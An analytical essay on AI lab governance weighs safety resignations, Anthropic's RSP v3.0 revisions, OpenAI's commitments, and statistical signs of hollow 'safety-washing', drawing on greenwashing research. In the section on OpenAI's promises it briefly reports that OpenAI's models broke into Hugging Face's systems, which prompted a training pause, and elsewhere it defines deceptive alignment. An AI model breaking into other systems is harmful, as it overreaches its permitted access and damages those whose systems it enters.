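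A resignation is better evidence when the person says specifically what went wrong. Leike named a shortage of compute, which other people and OpenAI's records could confirm or refute. Zoë Hitzig, who left OpenAI in February 2026 over advertising in ChatGPT, predicted that the business would create "strong incentives to override its own rules", and anyone can check later whether the company keeps its rules on advertisements. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, resigned the same week. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), but didn't explain what had happened. His letter may have been sincere, but outsiders can't check it. Critics made a similar complaint about Coxon, who revealed no specific wrongdoing, though Fortune (2026)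 praised him for giving up his shares.

### Should safety researchers stay?

People who worry about AI disagree about whether safety-minded employees should leave the frontier labs. One post from September 2026 is titled *Dear God, Please Do Not Resign In Protest*.

The opposite argument, that people should not work at a lab at all, was already familiar in 2025. One critic, whom software engineers often asked for advice, told all of them not to join. The critic argued that frontier labs mainly produce research that makes AI more capable, and that most of their safety work either contributes to that research or excuses it. On this view, a researcher who refuses to work on capabilities still contributes, because the company can use her results to improve its next product. The critic acknowledged that labs had done some important alignment research but thought it was too little and too late,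 and warned that people might not be allowed to take their discoveries elsewhere.

The usual answer is that concerned people can influence a lab from inside. The critic thought this required too many unlikely things: a researcher would have to reach a powerful position without adopting the company's outlook, then push the company against its financial interests and survive the reaction. The events of 2026 provide some evidence for both sides. Wang says she coined the term "pacing". Hundreds of her colleagues then used it in their letter, which both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed. She lost her job about two months later, though OpenAI denies that her safety views were a factor. The Hugging Face incident probably did more than any employee to make the companies accept the idea of slowing down.

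Some people say that a concerned researcher should take the job because someone less careful would otherwise get it. This is a good reason only if she does enough extra good on safety to outweigh what she adds to capabilities, and has no better use for her time. The critic doubted both, and recommended policy work or independent groups such as METR and Redwood Research. Marks, on the other side, has written that he does safety research at Anthropic because he hopes it will make the worst outcomes less likely.

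Insiders may also be able to warn the public at a critical moment. The critic objected that labs keep their most important information for senior staff, that an employee can usually sound the alarm only once, and that there may never be a single clear piece of evidence. A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on seniority. If a researcher has a 20% chance of changing what the lab does by resigning today, and an 80% chance by resigning once she has proof, then a senior researcher with a 30% chance of seeing such proof in time does slightly better by waiting (0.3 × 0.8 = 24%). A junior one with a 10% chance of seeing it does much worse (8%). Waiting also lets her do useful research, but a junior employee who says she is staying to blow the whistle should ask what evidence she expects to see.

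If most of the concerned people left, the independent groups would gain talented staff but lose much of their access. METR could investigate the Hugging Face break-in only because OpenAI gave it information, and it needed someone like Korbak inside the company to explain it.

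## Is a lab that weakens its own safety promises undermining safety?

Weakening a safety promise can leave people less safe even when the lab is honest about it, but what the change reveals about the lab's leaders depends on how they make it. Suppose a lab promises to hold back any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. If it releases such a model anyway, it breaks the promise. If it first announces that it will no longer hold these models back, and explains why, it revises the promise openly. If it edits the document on its website and hopes nobody notices, it revises the promise quietly. If it had promised only to "take appropriate measures", the wording would be vague enough to let it release the model without breaking or revising the promise.

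The public could end up with the same dangerous model in all four cases. An open revision at least gives staff, customers and legislators a chance to object before release. The vague promise is probably the most useful to an operator, because nobody can show that the company broke it.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, summarises the original policy as a commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

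The last version with that commitment was Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Every model had to meet ASL-2. ASL-3 required strong protection against misuse and against theft by criminals, and it applied to any model that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. If Anthropic couldn't show that a model fell well short of a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed that threshold.

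If a model needed ASL-3 and Anthropic couldn't provide it immediately, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could approve interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers. If no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic would replace the model with a less capable one or, if it couldn't protect the model from theft, delete the model's weights (its trained parameters). It would also pause training of any other model that had become as capable as the one that needed protection, until ASL-3 security was in place. Anthropic expected to need the harshest steps rarely.

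Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally".

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic promise | Don't train or deploy a model that could cause a catastrophe without adequate safeguards | Carry out the company's own plans, and recommend stronger safeguards for the whole industry |
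| Pausing | Pause training if a model becomes as capable as one that needs ASL-3 security and that security isn't ready | Delay a highly capable model if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all its close rivals have strong safeguards and it doesn't yet match them |
| Models already in use | Withdraw the model or delete its weights if interim measures fail | Explain in a published Risk Report whether the benefits justify the risks |
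| Less careful rivals | A footnote lets Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival crosses a threshold without equivalent ones | The board and an outside trust must approve a decision to proceed that relies heavily on comparisons with rivals |
| Future safeguards | Describe them before training a model that needs them | Publish goals that are "not hard commitments", and grade progress towards them |

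The new conditions for a delay don't cover the most likely situation. Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are all a few months from a highly capable model, and only one of the rivals has strong safeguards. Neither condition would require Anthropic to delay, because it has no clear lead and the other rival lacks strong safeguards. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether the conditions apply. The conditions are specific enough that the promise could bind Anthropic in principle, but it seems unlikely to do so often.

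Firstpost reported that Anthropic would no longer abide by its commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment. This slightly overstates the change, because the two conditions remain, but it is close to the practical effect. In April Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought a pause appropriate, but any company can do that, so the clarification added no commitment.

The old promise was also weaker than it looked. In 2023 Anthropic said it would write the ASL-4 measures before its models reached ASL-3. It activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, but the version of its policy that took effect that month (2.2) still left the details of ASL-4 to a future update. The next pause would therefore have depended on a standard Anthropic had not yet written. The footnote about rivals gave the company another way out of the promise, but only if it publicly acknowledged the overall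 risk and pressed the US government to act.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. A large laboratory trial it supported also gave ambiguous results. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the results are in.

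Second, governments had moved slowly and cared more about competitiveness than safety. Third, one company might be unable to meet the higher standards alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that described the strictest level of protection against theft as "currently not possible" and probably requiring help from national security agencies.

Anthropic added that it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. This counts in its favour, because a company that wanted only to keep its reputation would probably have left the pause in place and written an easy standard, and few outsiders would have noticed.

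In the new policy, Anthropic also argues against pausing alone. If one developer stopped to work on safety while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

An example with invented numbers illustrates when the argument works. Suppose the risk of a disaster depends on which lab is first to build a very powerful model. The risk is 4% if a careful lab is first without pausing, 2% if it is first after pausing, and 10% if its rival is first. Without a pause, the careful lab has a 70% chance of being first, so the overall risk is 0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 10% = 5.8%. If a long pause reduces that chance to 30%, the overall risk rises to 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 10% = 7.6%.

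A shorter pause might reduce the careful lab's chance of being first to 60% rather than 30%. The risk is then 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 10% = 5.2%, lower than without a pause. If the rival's chance of causing a disaster is also 4%, even the long pause helps, reducing the risk from 4% to 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 4% = 3.4%. So the argument depends on rivals being much less careful and on the pause giving up much of the lead. People at any lab can easily believe both.

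In 2025 a committed critic of Anthropic, who admitted that the analysis wasn't balanced, argued that the company's founders had helped create the AI race. Citing Karen Hao's reporting, the critic said that Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, wanted to train GPT-3 on ten thousand chips at once, while some colleagues preferred to scale up gradually. Amodei thought OpenAI should scale as fast as possible but delay releasing the model so that it had time to make it safe. The critic doubted that others would soon have done the same anyway, because Google's leaders and Chinese investors didn't commit large sums until after ChatGPT.

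Any figure for how much the founders sped things up is a guess, and the critic gives no calculation for the estimate of "at least a few years" for OpenAI as a whole. Even if that estimate is right, it doesn't settle whether Anthropic should pause alone in 2026, because its rivals now exist. But it does give people a reason to be suspicious when the same leaders argue again that they have to stay ahead for safety.

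The change also came at an awkward time. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had reported that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, couldn't fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but that this was becoming hard to rule out confidently and that doing so relied on more subjective judgement than the company would like. Under the old policy, a model that could dramatically speed up AI progress would have needed at least ASL-4 security, meant to stop governments from stealing it. Anthropic therefore gave up the promise when it could see that keeping it might soon become difficult. It acknowledged this, writing that it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels.

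Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, appreciated Anthropic's honesty and thought that officially breaking commitments showed "higher integrity than silently breaking them later". But he thought Anthropic had basically given up on hard barriers to releasing models and would now rely on arguments it found reasonable.

The strongest evidence that the change weakened safety is Anthropic's own account of what had worked. It said that treating safeguards as requirements for launching models had made their importance clear to a growing organisation and sped up progress. For example, it developed better filters for dangerous content to meet ASL-3. Anthropic hopes that published goals will have a similar effect, and by April it had met two of them. But one was only to launch some security research projects, and the other was to write an internal report. In the new policy, Anthropic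 also acknowledges that such work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". When the work conflicts with a launch, a manager will probably find a public goal easier to postpone than a requirement.

The new policy adds some useful checks. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and METR has since reviewed part of one. If Anthropic removes important information from the public version of a report that covers a highly capable model, outsiders must review the report. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body meant to hold the company to its public mission, the power to approve the reviewers. These checks make it easier to learn how dangerous Anthropic thinks its models are, but they don't require it to stop.

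### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, organised the publication of *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories call Anthropic "not a safe AI company". They object that the company warns self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and that it uses safety branding to win over investors, employees and the public.

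They accept that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but they single out Anthropic because it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company" and profits from that reputation. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) likewise describes a disconnect between the company's branding and its conduct. The complaint is that Anthropic's words don't match its decisions, so it wouldn't apply to a company that built the same models without mentioning safety. Anthropic could partly answer it just by talking less about the dangers, which would help nobody.

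The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, as saying that the signatories "disagree on almost everything". The breadth of the coalition suggests that people can distrust Anthropic without sharing a particular theory of AI risk. But Verdon presumably doesn't want Anthropic to pause, so the signatures are poor evidence for any particular remedy. Some signatories also have competing interests. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded xAI and now runs River AI.

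According to Constantin, the Center for AI Safety accused Anthropic of presenting self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage while warning about it, dropping its unilateral commitments to pause, and lobbying to weaken safety bills. On the first charge, Anthropic was candid with investors about the danger, though candour about a risk doesn't justify taking it. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

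The signatories also wrote that Anthropic had "quietly weakened" its pledges. This doesn't fit the February change, which the company announced in a long post that gave its reasons and linked to the new text. It better fits a change from May 2025, the month Anthropic activated ASL-3, when the company narrowed the security standard by amending a footnote. The old text had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new text excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders, and it counted insiders as sophisticated if they had lasting access to the systems that process the model's weights or could request temporary access.

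Anthropic recorded the amendment in its public log and called it minor. An employee who could request access may be one of the people best placed to steal a model, so the change seems more than minor. The revision wasn't entirely quiet, but few people read changes to footnotes. A company that has to meet a standard within weeks also has an obvious reason to narrow it.

The log also includes small promises that Anthropic broke and then disclosed. In 2024 the company admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic methods for getting the best performance from a model, though it judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It also extended the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work, it said. The longer interval may have been sensible, but a company that relaxes a rule after missing a deadline could do the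 same when more is at stake.

The lobbying charge is harder to assess. In October someone leaked a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted. According to *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the company had turned its published proposals into legal language for a few congressional offices, and that the draft didn't include everything the company wanted. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the draft would have overridden so much state law that it wasn't clearly better than passing nothing, but also finds it stronger in some ways than an existing bill in Congress. A company trying only to avoid regulation would have had little reason to add the stronger provisions.

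An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company had tried to create a "race to the top" by showing that a lab could build AI carefully and succeed commercially. Some evidence supports this, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first one. But if rivals copy a leader's stricter rules, they may also copy its looser ones. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* warns of a "vicious cycle" in which looser commitments speed up AI development and faster development encourages companies to loosen them further. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community".

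Anthropic has kept some limits even when that was expensive. It sought assurances that the US military wouldn't use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused to accept any restrictions. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026. The Next Web reported in October that Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case.

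Accepting the government's terms would have been much easier, so the refusal is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders will make sacrifices for some principles. It is weaker evidence that they would pause development, since a pause could delay every model the company plans to build. The limits were also narrower than an earlier ban on military uses. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among the companies that once had such a ban and gradually reversed it between 2024 and 2026. "Boy oh boy has that changed," Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute and signed the November statement, said in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

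### OpenAI's promises

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI went further than promising a pause. It said that if another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger, it suggested, might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But OpenAI would judge whether a project met these conditions, so its leaders could always decide that none did. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) quotes another passage of the charter, in which OpenAI argued that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because advocacy alone would not be enough. Leaders who believe this will find it hard to decide that it is time to stop competing.

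In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to let it adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. The clause closely resembles Anthropic's old footnote. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk and left it to other policies. Both revisions were public. The clause about rivals makes the rest of the framework less reliable, though outsiders would at least know when OpenAI used it, because the company must announce any adjustment.

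The change in OpenAI's tax filings got less publicity. Farrow and Marantz reported in The New Yorker that when asked for its most significant activities on a recent form, OpenAI didn't mention safety, although it had on earlier forms. The company replied that its mission hadn't changed and that it was still investing in safety. A description on a tax form is not a promise, and whoever filled it in may have just shortened the answer. The omission alone is very weak evidence of how OpenAI treats safety work. It would be stronger evidence if the company's budgets had changed in the same year.

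OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 is evidence on the other side. As described earlier, it paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run. In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) writes that the company paused some training because of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI also tightened internal security after early evidence of the hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk. So the break-in, rather than the rating, seems to have prompted the pause. OpenAI began releasing Astra shortly before Kahn's article appeared on 8 September.

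OpenAI's pause is directly relevant to Anthropic's argument because OpenAI stopped some of its training without waiting for its rivals and was still releasing its new flagship within weeks. A lab can evidently survive a short pause on its own, but two weeks is too short to show what would happen if a lab stopped for six months, which is closer to the time a new security standard might take. OpenAI also paused after its models had already broken into another company, whereas a pause promised in advance is meant to make a lab stop before that happens.

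Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common and that he wanted the labs' frameworks to become mandatory, with outside enforcement. He also wrote that the best argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly was "the need to build defensive systems". Kahn calls this argument circular because it answers the dangers of powerful AI with more powerful AI. Pachocki's position is close to Anthropic's, since both want stricter rules for everyone and see reasons to keep developing AI until those rules exist.

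### Who is accountable in the companies' own words?

De and colleagues examined how OpenAI, Google and Anthropic write about safety in public. They searched each company's website for seven words, including "harm", "trust" and "accountability", took the top 25 results for each company, and removed duplicates and irrelevant pages. The final 75 documents, collected by July 2025, were 38 company updates, 28 opinion pieces and nine help or research pages.

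The team used critical discourse analysis, a method for studying how people use language to gain or keep authority. Two researchers developed a list of themes by separately coding samples of the documents and comparing their results. One of them then coded the whole collection. The team looked at what the companies discussed, how they discussed it and what they left out.

De and colleagues found that the companies spread responsibility for safety among themselves, users, governments and civil society. Accountability, which the researchers define as the obligation to explain and justify actual harms, remained unclear. Google, for instance, wrote that companies and developers were on the front line against bad actors, but also urged governments to be cautious about changing liability law. Anthropic wanted regulation to be "as surgical as possible". The companies also described safety as something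 that keeps evolving and can't be settled before release. The researchers think this gives the companies leeway for failures.

Anthropic's policies partly fit this pattern. In both version 2.2 and version 3.0, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision about safeguards or risks, so an outsider knows whom to blame. Staff can report violations anonymously, and Anthropic must take corrective action, but it investigates the reports itself, and neither version sets a penalty for executives who make a bad decision. Anthropic also calls its policy "a living document", which is reasonable when the technology changes fast, but makes it harder to say that any particular revision went too far.

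De and colleagues acknowledge most of their study's considerable limits. They read only public texts from three companies, their interpretations can't be generalised, and they saw none of the companies' internal documents or practices. Even so, they conclude that companies' talk of participation often hides merely symbolic engagement. To show this, they would need to know what the companies did with the advice they received. Two labs could publish the same sentence about welcoming outside experts, but one might delay a model because an expert found a flaw, while the other might release its model on schedule despite a similar finding.

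## How can one tell hollow safety talk from honest disagreement or error?

Hollow and honest safety talk sound the same, so the only useful evidence is something that happens more often at labs that weaken safety work than at labs that don't. Critics often skip this test and point to a reorganisation, a resignation or a missed target, all of which happen at well-run companies too.

Suppose managers are hollowing out safety work at 20 of 100 labs. With no other information, the chance that a given lab is one of these bad labs is 20%. Now suppose the lab reorganises its safety team, which 60% of bad labs and 40% of good ones do in a given year. That makes 12 bad labs and 32 good ones that reorganise, so the chance that this lab is bad rises only slightly, to 12 in 44, or about 27%.

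Now suppose that the head of research refuses to record a safety review. If this happens at 50% of bad labs and 5% of good ones, it happens at 10 bad labs and 4 good ones, and the chance rises to 10 in 14, or 71%. The general rule is

new odds = old odds × (how often bad labs show the sign ÷ how often good labs show it)

The old odds were 1 to 4. The reorganisation multiplies them by 1.5 and the refusal multiplies them by 10.

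All these figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. People most often forget to consider how often good labs show the sign. Lawyers sometimes advise companies not to put things in writing, so perhaps 25% of good labs would refuse to record a review. The refusal would then raise the estimate only to 33%.

The starting figure matters too. After the original refusal, someone who began at 50% should end at 91%, and someone who began at 5% should end at 34%. Two people can therefore agree about what happened, reason soundly, and still disagree about the lab.

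The best place to start is probably a company's record. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American industrial sites that had promised to police their own compliance with the Clean Air Act. Sites that had often broken the rules before were significantly less likely to keep the promise. A site was more likely to keep it if regulators closely watched the site and its competitors, and if it had made the promise without an explicit threat of penalties.

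### Signs with a common cause

One can combine several signs by multiplying the odds once for each, but only if each sign would be news to someone who already knew about the others. Suppose three researchers resign after the reorganisation, and each resignation is also 1.5 times as common at bad labs. Someone who counts the reorganisation and the resignations as four separate signs will multiply by 1.5 four times and get 56%. But if all three left because they disliked their new manager, they would probably have left a good lab after the same reorganisation, so the estimate should stay near 27%.

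The same mistake can happen with witnesses. If two former employees describe the refusal to record a review, multiplying the odds by ten for each gives a probability of 96%. But if one of them only heard about it from the other, their accounts count as one, and the probability is still 71%.

### Which signs are strong?

The table grades some signs for each of the three main ways to weaken safety work. The grades are judgements, because nobody has counted how often these things happen at labs of either kind.

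| Route | Sign | Strength | Who can see it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding resources | The company announces a safety budget without a total or a schedule | Weak | Anyone | It hides all its computing figures from rivals |
| Withholding resources | The safety team loses to product launches every quarter | Medium | Colleagues | Chips are short, and other research teams lose too |
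| Withholding resources | Managers tell the team one thing about its budget and the board another | Strong | A director who talks to the team | The budget changed between the two conversations |
| Relabelling research | The annual safety report includes work that also improves products | Weak | Anyone | The work serves both purposes |
| Relabelling research | The company claims that a project makes models safer but names no test it could fail | Medium | Outside researchers | Nobody has invented a good test yet |
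| Relabelling research | A project gets a safety label but keeps the same plans, staff and targets | Strong | Colleagues | The old label was wrong |
| Avoiding checks | The company reorganises its reviewers | Weak | Anyone | Reviewers may do better work close to the engineers |
| Avoiding checks | The company drops a limit the first time it would delay a product | Medium | Anyone, for a published limit | The first real use exposed a flaw in the limit |
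| Avoiding checks | A manager refuses to record a review or who approved the release | Strong | Colleagues and directors | Lawyers advised against written records |

Most of the strong signs are visible only from inside the company. An outsider who collects weak signs may never reach a confident verdict, especially since many of them share a cause. Asking a question that a good lab could easily answer usually works better. For example, when a company promises a safety team a percentage of its compute, a journalist can ask what total the percentage refers to and when the team will receive it. A refusal to answer is only a weak sign of hollow talk, because companies keep quiet for many reasons.

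Insiders can often test the innocent explanation directly. If the budget really changed between the two conversations, someone must have decided to change it on a particular date. If a colleague says that the lawyers have waived a review, an insider can ask the lawyers, as Mira Murati did at OpenAI. A company that drops a limit because it was badly designed should be able to replace it with one that could still stop a launch.

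### Mistake, disagreement or bias

Even strong signs leave open whether anyone meant to weaken the work. Honest mistakes should sometimes help the safety team. Suppose the manager who allocates chips makes six mistakes in a year, and all six leave the team with too few. If each mistake was equally likely to go either way, this would happen only one time in 64. That is good evidence of bias, though the team may not have noticed or reported mistakes that helped it. It is poor evidence of intent, because a manager with a launch date may favour the launch without realising it.

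The manager's actions after someone points out a mistake are more informative. A manager who misread the schedule can give the team its chips the following week. One who apologises and then makes the same mistake next quarter can no longer claim not to have known.

People who honestly disagree usually say so to those who would object. A research director might think theoretical alignment work is a waste of chips and tell the alignment team this before cutting its share. The team can then argue back, and may win. If she praises the work to the team but calls it a waste in the budget meeting, the team can't argue back because it doesn't know there is a dispute.

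### Signs in a lab's favour

By the same arithmetic, evidence can count in a lab's favour. Suppose that in a given year 30% of the 80 good labs and 5% of the 20 bad ones publish a result that makes their own newest model look dangerous. That is 24 good labs and one bad one, so publishing such a result lowers the estimated chance that a lab is bad from 20% to 4%.

Accepting a delay is also a good sign, provided the lab could have released the model on time and a leader who wasn't committed to safety would have done so. A delay caused by the late arrival of chips doesn't show commitment, because the lab had no choice.

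Support for critics is probably harder to fake, because it gives power to someone who may use it to criticise again. In *What just happened?*, Ngo argues that the alignment community has often trusted people because they gave money to charity or made other altruistic sacrifices, such as becoming vegan. He thinks altruism is very different from integrity, and that criticising powerful people when few others do is much stronger evidence of integrity. His few examples include Kokotajlo and, to some extent, Anthropic's stand against the Trump administration. By the same reasoning, a manager who promotes the person who delayed a launch gives better evidence of integrity than one who donates a tenth of their salary.

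Silence from respected employees is much weaker evidence than people tend to assume. Ngo found no public criticism of OpenAI that Paul Christiano made while working there, and thinks people took Christiano's good judgement as a reason to trust the company's strategy. Ngo adds that he and most other alignment researchers at OpenAI did no better. An employee who would never criticise an employer in public will stay silent at good and bad labs alike, so outsiders can learn nothing from that employee's silence.

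Some evidence from other industries supports trusting companies that report their own failures. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that firms that voluntarily disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators had already begun to inspect such firms less, and the results suggest they were right to. Anthropic's admission that it had finished some tests three days late is a small reason of the same kind to trust it. But environmental regulators could check whether a firm had improved, and nobody has comparable records for AI labs.

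Insincere people can also learn to imitate any published list of good signs. A commenter on *Beware safety-washing* said that anyone who could stop companies from faking concern could probably also solve deceptive alignment, the problem of an AI that behaves well only until it no longer has to.

### Publishing the reasons for a decision

Ngo proposes a way to make both mistakes and disagreements easier to recognise. People who make complicated decisions would publish their cruxes, the beliefs that would change the decision if they proved false. If events disproved one of these beliefs, they would admit it, and if they came to rely on a different belief, they would say that publicly too.

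Suppose a research director closes her lab's separate alignment team and moves its members into the teams that train models. She writes that she expects them to catch faults earlier, and that she will restore the old team if outside testers find as many serious faults in the next two models as in the last two. The reorganisation is weak evidence of whether she is sincere, but her reaction if the testers do find as many faults will be much better evidence. She might restore the team, or explain what else she has learned that justifies the new arrangement. If she never mentions the prediction again, her colleagues have a specific reason to trust her less.

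Ngo prefers statements by individuals because he thinks group statements tend to produce "accountability sinks", where nobody in particular has to answer for the result. He gives the example of Dario Amodei, who, by Ngo's account, intended Anthropic not to advance AI capabilities but didn't discuss this publicly. If Amodei had, employees and other researchers could have responded when the company began to push the frontier. Without a public statement, people can easily disagree about what he intended and how firmly.

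Ngo applies the rule to himself. He has written that research is robustly valuable if it aims at deep scientific understanding and people of high integrity do it, and he invites readers to see whether he sticks to this. The first condition is hard to check and the second is harder, so his crux is less useful than that of the research director, who named a number that other people would measure.

An operator could publish a crux that will almost certainly never fail, such as "I would stop if I thought this was dangerous". Executives also have beliefs they can't publish, such as those about a rival's secret model, but they could write these down and give them to a director to open a year later.

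### What research on greenwashing has found

Researchers have tested several similar signs on companies' climate promises, which they can compare with emissions. The amount of talk appears to be useless as a sign. Chortareas, Kou and Ventouri (2026), in *Measuring climate credibility?*, used data on 2,707 public companies from 2010 to 2021. How much a company talked about climate in its prepared remarks to investors did not predict how its emissions changed over the next one, two or three years.

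Chortareas and colleagues also studied an index that divides a company's growth in emissions by its earlier climate talk. Emissions can rise when a company grows and fall when it sells a factory, so a high score doesn't mean that anyone lied or missed a target. Companies with higher scores borrowed a smaller share of their debt from banks, which might suggest that they were avoiding scrutiny. But the link shrank by about four-fifths, and was no longer statistically significant, when the researchers compared each company with itself over time. Comparing one lab's ratio of safety talk to safety spending with another's could have the same problem, so a change within one lab would be better evidence.

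Vague promises are a slightly better sign of hollow talk. In *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives*, Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to find climate commitments in companies' annual reports, and measured the share that lacked specifics such as a number. They found that companies with a larger share of vague commitments increased their total emissions faster from 2017 to 2020, but found no clear link over the whole period from 2010 to 2020. Companies with vaguer commitments also tended to have more environmental controversies the following year. Vagueness is probably an even weaker sign at an AI lab, because of the uncertainty about future models mentioned earlier.

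Companies that supported a voluntary scheme for disclosing climate risks made, if anything, vaguer commitments, while companies that an investor group had singled out for questioning made more specific ones. This fits the advice to ask a lab precise questions, and suggests that a lab deserves little credit for signing up to general principles.

The most useful result for judging labs concerns promises that companies stop mentioning. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) followed 1,041 companies whose targets for cutting emissions ended in 2020. Of these, 633 met their targets, 88 missed them, and 320 never reported the outcome. So 12% of the companies that reported an outcome had failed. Jiang and colleagues used published emissions to work out results for the silent companies with absolute targets, and found that 63% would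 have failed. The comparison is rough because the two groups had different mixes of targets. Some of the silent companies also had a good excuse, because they had replaced the old target with a more ambitious one.

Anyone could do the same with AI labs by listing their promises and deadlines, then checking what each lab reports when the deadline arrives. For instance, OpenAI gave itself until July 2027, four years in all, to solve superintelligence alignment. It is harder to check whether a lab would have kept a promise it no longer mentions, because safety work has no equivalent of published emissions data.

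Visible structures seem to be poor signs of sincerity. IESE Insight's *When Playing Green Backfires* describes a study that compared the environmental actions of 325 American companies in highly polluting industries with The Wall Street Journal's coverage of them. Environmental patents and executive pay tied to environmental criteria improved a company's reputation most. Board committees on the environment did little, which surprised the researchers, and so did membership of a government programme that didn't penalise members who failed to improve. Trademarks with a green theme also helped, though almost any company can buy one. The study measured reputation, not pollution, so it is better evidence of what impresses journalists than of which companies were sincere.

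### False accusations and too much charity

Dorfleitner and Utz (2023), in *Green, green, it's green they say*, report that a false accusation of greenwashing harms a company's legitimacy in the same way as a true one. They also find no widely accepted way to measure greenwashing, and note that the judgment depends heavily on the accuser's idea of what counts as green.

This makes the charge easy to use against anyone who favours a different approach to safety, as the commenter under Vaintrob's post feared, and a rival company could repeat it. One test is whether accusers apply the same standard to their friends. *Beware safety-washing* recommends criticising organisations for specific harmful acts and explaining why the work they publicise doesn't address the risks. A company can answer specific criticism like this much more easily than it can prove that it cares about safety.

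Accusations also tend to fall on the people who admit the most. Only three of the 88 companies that missed their emissions targets got any press coverage for it, and all three had acknowledged the failure. Shares in two of them, Kraft Heinz and FedEx, fell about 6% and 4% relative to expectations in the days around the articles. Two cases are weak evidence about share prices, but other companies could easily conclude that it is safer to say nothing about a missed target.

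Some companies do seem to draw that conclusion. Chad Carlos and Ben Lewis studied 18 years of data on an index of the most sustainable 10% of companies in each industry. Companies that faced boycotts or protests became less likely to publicise their place in the index, according to *Green hush campaigns against sustainable businesses cause them to go silent*. Carlos and Lewis warn campaigners that monitoring can stifle the practices it is meant to encourage. Lyon and Maxwell's economic model in *Greenwash* gives a similar result: pressure from activists deters misleading claims but leads some firms to disclose less. A lab that expects every safety report to be used against it might likewise publish fewer of them.

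For *An investigation of how and why organizations enact greenhushing*, Khan, Acuti and colleagues (2025) studied 300 hotels and interviewed 16 service marketers. The marketers were cautious because they feared accusations, but also because they lacked confidence in their own practices. The less sustainable hotels were especially likely to play down sustainability. Criticism may therefore silence some companies that had little to report anyway.

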